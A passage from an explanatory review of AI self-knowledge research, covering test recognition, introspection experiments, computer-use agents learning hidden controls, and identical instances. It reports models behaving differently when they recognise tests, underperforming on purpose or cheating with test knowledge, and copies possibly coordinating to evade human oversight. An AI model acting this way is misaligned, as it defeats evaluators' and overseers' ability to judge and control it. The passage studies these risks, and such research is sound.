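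A test provides less information if the model recognises it and behaves differently as a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the cases it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises none of 100 test cases, it has a 0.6% chance of passing them all. If it recognises 90 of them, that chance rises to 60%, although the model is just as dangerous in real use.

Recognising its situation doesn't always make a model behave better. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The same reasoning would be harmful if the model mistook a real system for a simulation. Models may also underperform on purpose or use their knowledge of a test to cheat.

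Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned so often that it was being tested that the results were unreliable. Li and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of how recognisable each test is alongside its results. That would help readers decide how much to trust a clean result, but it wouldn't show how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

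### Does a model have inside information about itself?

A model can describe itself correctly without any access to its own workings, because its developers may have trained it to write "I am a language model". To test whether a model has such access, researchers need to check whether it can predict some fact about itself better than an outsider with the same evidence can.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict their own behaviour without first writing out any reasoning. They might ask a model what the second letter of its answer would be if it had to continue a list of animals. In a separate conversation, they gave it the list and checked its answer against the prediction.

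Without special training, models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and trained a second model on the same examples. On new kinds of task, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time.

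GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving meaningfully after about 10,000 examples and levelled off at 35.2%. In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a Claude model, without any new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

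*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model may predict its own behaviour better than another model can because the two had different training data or learn in different ways. For example, Llama might learn Llama-like patterns more easily from examples, without consulting its own internal states. Testing the models in both directions rules out the explanation that one is better at prediction, but not this one. The result after the change in behaviour is harder to explain this way, because the model received no examples of its new self-predictions.

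Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behavior by simulating it. To predict the second letter of its answer, for example, it would work out the word and then pick out the letter before writing anything. This would explain why the trained models failed to predict the length of their answers or the main character of a story they would write. A model can't fit a long computation inside a shorter one, and the same limit applies to the program that tries to simulate its own next decision. The advantage of self-prediction also disappeared for some short answers. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked if it was sure.

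Self-knowledge can also come from training on behaviour alone. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* recounts that Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code, and that the models could then state that their code was insecure. This reverses the order of the Pangolin experiment, since the behaviour came before the description. But under Binder and colleagues' definition, such a report counts as introspection only if a stronger model with the same training data couldn't report the same fact. Another model that read the insecure code might well describe it correctly.

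### Changing the model's state and asking about it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, changed the activations of Claude models and asked whether they noticed. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded a model's activations when a user asked about dust and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the pattern to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation. In the prompt, he told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it detected one.

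To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identify the word correctly. This rules out cases where the model starts writing about the injected word, reads its own output and infers what happened. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and location in the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

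If half of all trials contain an injection, a report that names the right word is strong evidence of one. But if the model names the word in 20% of injected trials and denies noticing anything in the other 80%, a denial lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study, uses this even split and tells the model about it. It also assesses separately whether the model detects an injection and whether it can name the concept.

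One objection is that the models may only be imitating the many people who describe their thoughts in the training text. Lindsey accepts that many of the details in the models' reports may be invented. For example, Opus 4.1 called an injected thought "overly intense", which nobody could check. His experiment supports only the models' claims that a thought was injected and that it concerned a particular word. When he asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the set-up, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injected word.

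Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to self-location, because it tests whether a model can tell which words in a conversation are its own. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as Opus 4.1's previous reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model said the word was an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to its activations just before the inserted reply, the model said it had meant to write the word. Apparently it had checked its earlier internal state instead of judging only whether the word made sense.

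Hardened AIXI similarly compares the action it would have chosen with the action that occurred. An agent that could do this reliably could better distinguish its own errors from faults in its tools or text that someone else had inserted into its record, which would make its account of a failure more useful to the people repairing it. Lindsey's results are too inconsistent for anyone to rely on such an account yet.

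### Learning what the controls do

An agent that uses a computer has to learn which events on the screen its commands cause. This is the software version of finding one's body, and it can happen within a session. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Move*, built a set of six short mouse tasks to measure it. They sort tasks by the evidence an agent needs:

- **No probe.** The agent can already work out the right action from what it sees and knows.
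- **A probe that reveals the answer.** Ten identical icons hide different labels, and each label appears when the cursor reaches its icon.
- **A probe that the agent must compare with its command.** The same mouse movement has a larger or smaller effect in different sessions, so the agent needs to know both how far it moved the mouse and what happened.

In one task, called Drag, the agent has to move a shape into a matching outline. In the ordinary version, the shape moves exactly as far as the mouse does. In the other version, the cursor stays at the centre of the screen and the view moves instead. The shape also moves by

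distance moved = g × distance commanded,

where g is a hidden number that stays fixed for the session. If the agent commands 100 pixels and the shape moves 70, then g is 0.7. To move the shape another 350 pixels, the agent should command 500. A single informative move is enough to calculate g, provided that the agent knows the rule and can measure the movement.

The current general-purpose models did well at the ordinary versions and badly at the others. These are success rates over 150 sessions of each task:

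| Agent | Drag, ordinary | Drag, moving view | Ten icons, ordinary | Ten icons, moving view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 2.0% | 100% | 56.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 4.7% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 6.0% | 100% | 3.3% |
| LatentLearner-9B | 96.0% | 41.3% | 99.3% | 40.7% |

Lu and colleagues trained LatentLearner-9B, a much smaller model, on 24,000 demonstrations of the six tasks. Further training by trial and error raised its success rate with the moving view to 92.0% on Drag and 75.3% on the ten icons.

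The gap between the versions reflects more than failure to learn g, because the moving view is also unfamiliar and the target started off screen in a third of the Drag sessions. In another pair of tasks, the agent has to rotate part of a picture using a control whose strength and direction are both hidden. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 65.3% and 56.7% of the time, so it can sometimes adapt to an unknown control.

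The agents failed partly because of how they explored. Some pressed or released the mouse button before checking what their last movement had done, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes aligned the picture correctly and then kept moving. Lu and colleagues added two sentences to its instructions, one telling it to explore first and the other explaining the kind of view. On the same 50 sessions, its successes rose from 1 to 11 on Drag and from 28 to 41 on the ten icons. Since they added both sentences at once, we can't tell how much of the gain came from exploring.

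Success doesn't prove that an agent has worked out g, either, because it could finish the task by repeated correction. If g is 0.7, an agent that starts 350 pixels away and always commands the remaining distance will have errors of 105, 32, 9 and 3 pixels after its first four moves. The researchers therefore checked whether LatentLearner-9B commanded larger movements when g was small. With trial-and-error training, the correlation between its commands, adjusted for the remaining distance, and the ideal correction of 1/g rose from 0.61 to 0.80. This suggests that it had learned to adjust to the session's controls.

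As with the game-playing programs, learning to search took far longer than the search itself. For each pair of tasks, the trial-and-error stage of training used 5,120 practice problems with five attempts at each. The hidden values in these problems came from the same range as in the test.

### Which instance am I?

Some facts about a session don't affect anything the instance receives. Suppose a company starts two instances with the same weights, instructions and files, one in London and one in Tokyo. If their input never depends on the city, neither instance can work out where it is, just as the robot could not tell which of two indistinguishable points it was at. Berglund and colleagues make the same point about training and testing, which can look identical to the model. An instance could learn its location from a message saying "you are in Tokyo", if it had reason to trust the message.

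This can cause trouble when instances have to share work. Suppose two instances receive the same request to divide two jobs without communicating. If each writes its most likely answer, they will choose the same job. If each chooses at random, they will still pick the same job half the time. One bit of outside information, such as a label of 1 for one instance and 2 for the other, solves the problem.

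Instances that can communicate could make their own labels. If ten of them each pick a random number from one to a million, the chance that any two match is about 0.005%. They can then exchange numbers and take jobs in numerical order. The numbers distinguish the instances but don't show which machine each one is on.

Identical instances can coordinate more easily when they all need to make the same choice. A model that can predict itself can also predict its copies, and Binder and colleagues warn that such a model might coordinate with other instances without communicating. This would help copies that have to agree on a file name, but it could also help them evade human oversight. In their tests, however, training a model to predict itself did not clearly improve how well it coordinated with its copies.

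*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* examines whether a model regards its copies as itself. The researchers tell a model that another deployment has the same parameters, context, objective and preferences, and ask whether it considers that deployment to be itself. They also propose replacing the model with either an identical deployment or an unrelated model that can do the task equally well. Accepting the identical replacement more readily suggests that the model treats the copy as another self. Such answers can show what a model identifies with, but a model that calls its copy "me" may still be unable to tell which of the two it is.

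### Which limits apply to language models?

Limits that depend only on the available evidence, such as Fano's inequality, apply to a language model as to any other agent. In the ordinary version of the ten-icon task, each look shows one icon's label. An agent that starts with no clue therefore needs 5.4 looks on average to know where the target is, even if it reasons perfectly.

The guarantees for ideal learners don't carry over directly to language models. Solomonoff's limit on total error and its counterpart for embedded Bayesian agents assume a Bayesian learner with a grain of truth, meaning that its prior gives the true environment a nonzero probability. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, and nobody can look up the resulting prior. During a session, the network may respond to new input much as a Bayesian would, but the theorems don't guarantee this.

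Lu and colleagues state when an agent can identify a hidden control. Two possible values must look the same beforehand, respond differently to some probe and require different actions afterwards. We can't tell from this condition how many probes an agent will use. For Drag, we can at least compare that number with the ideal, which is one informative move. To judge how quickly an agent recognises a test, we would also need to know how often each clue appears in tests and in real use, and those frequencies change whenever developers write new tests.
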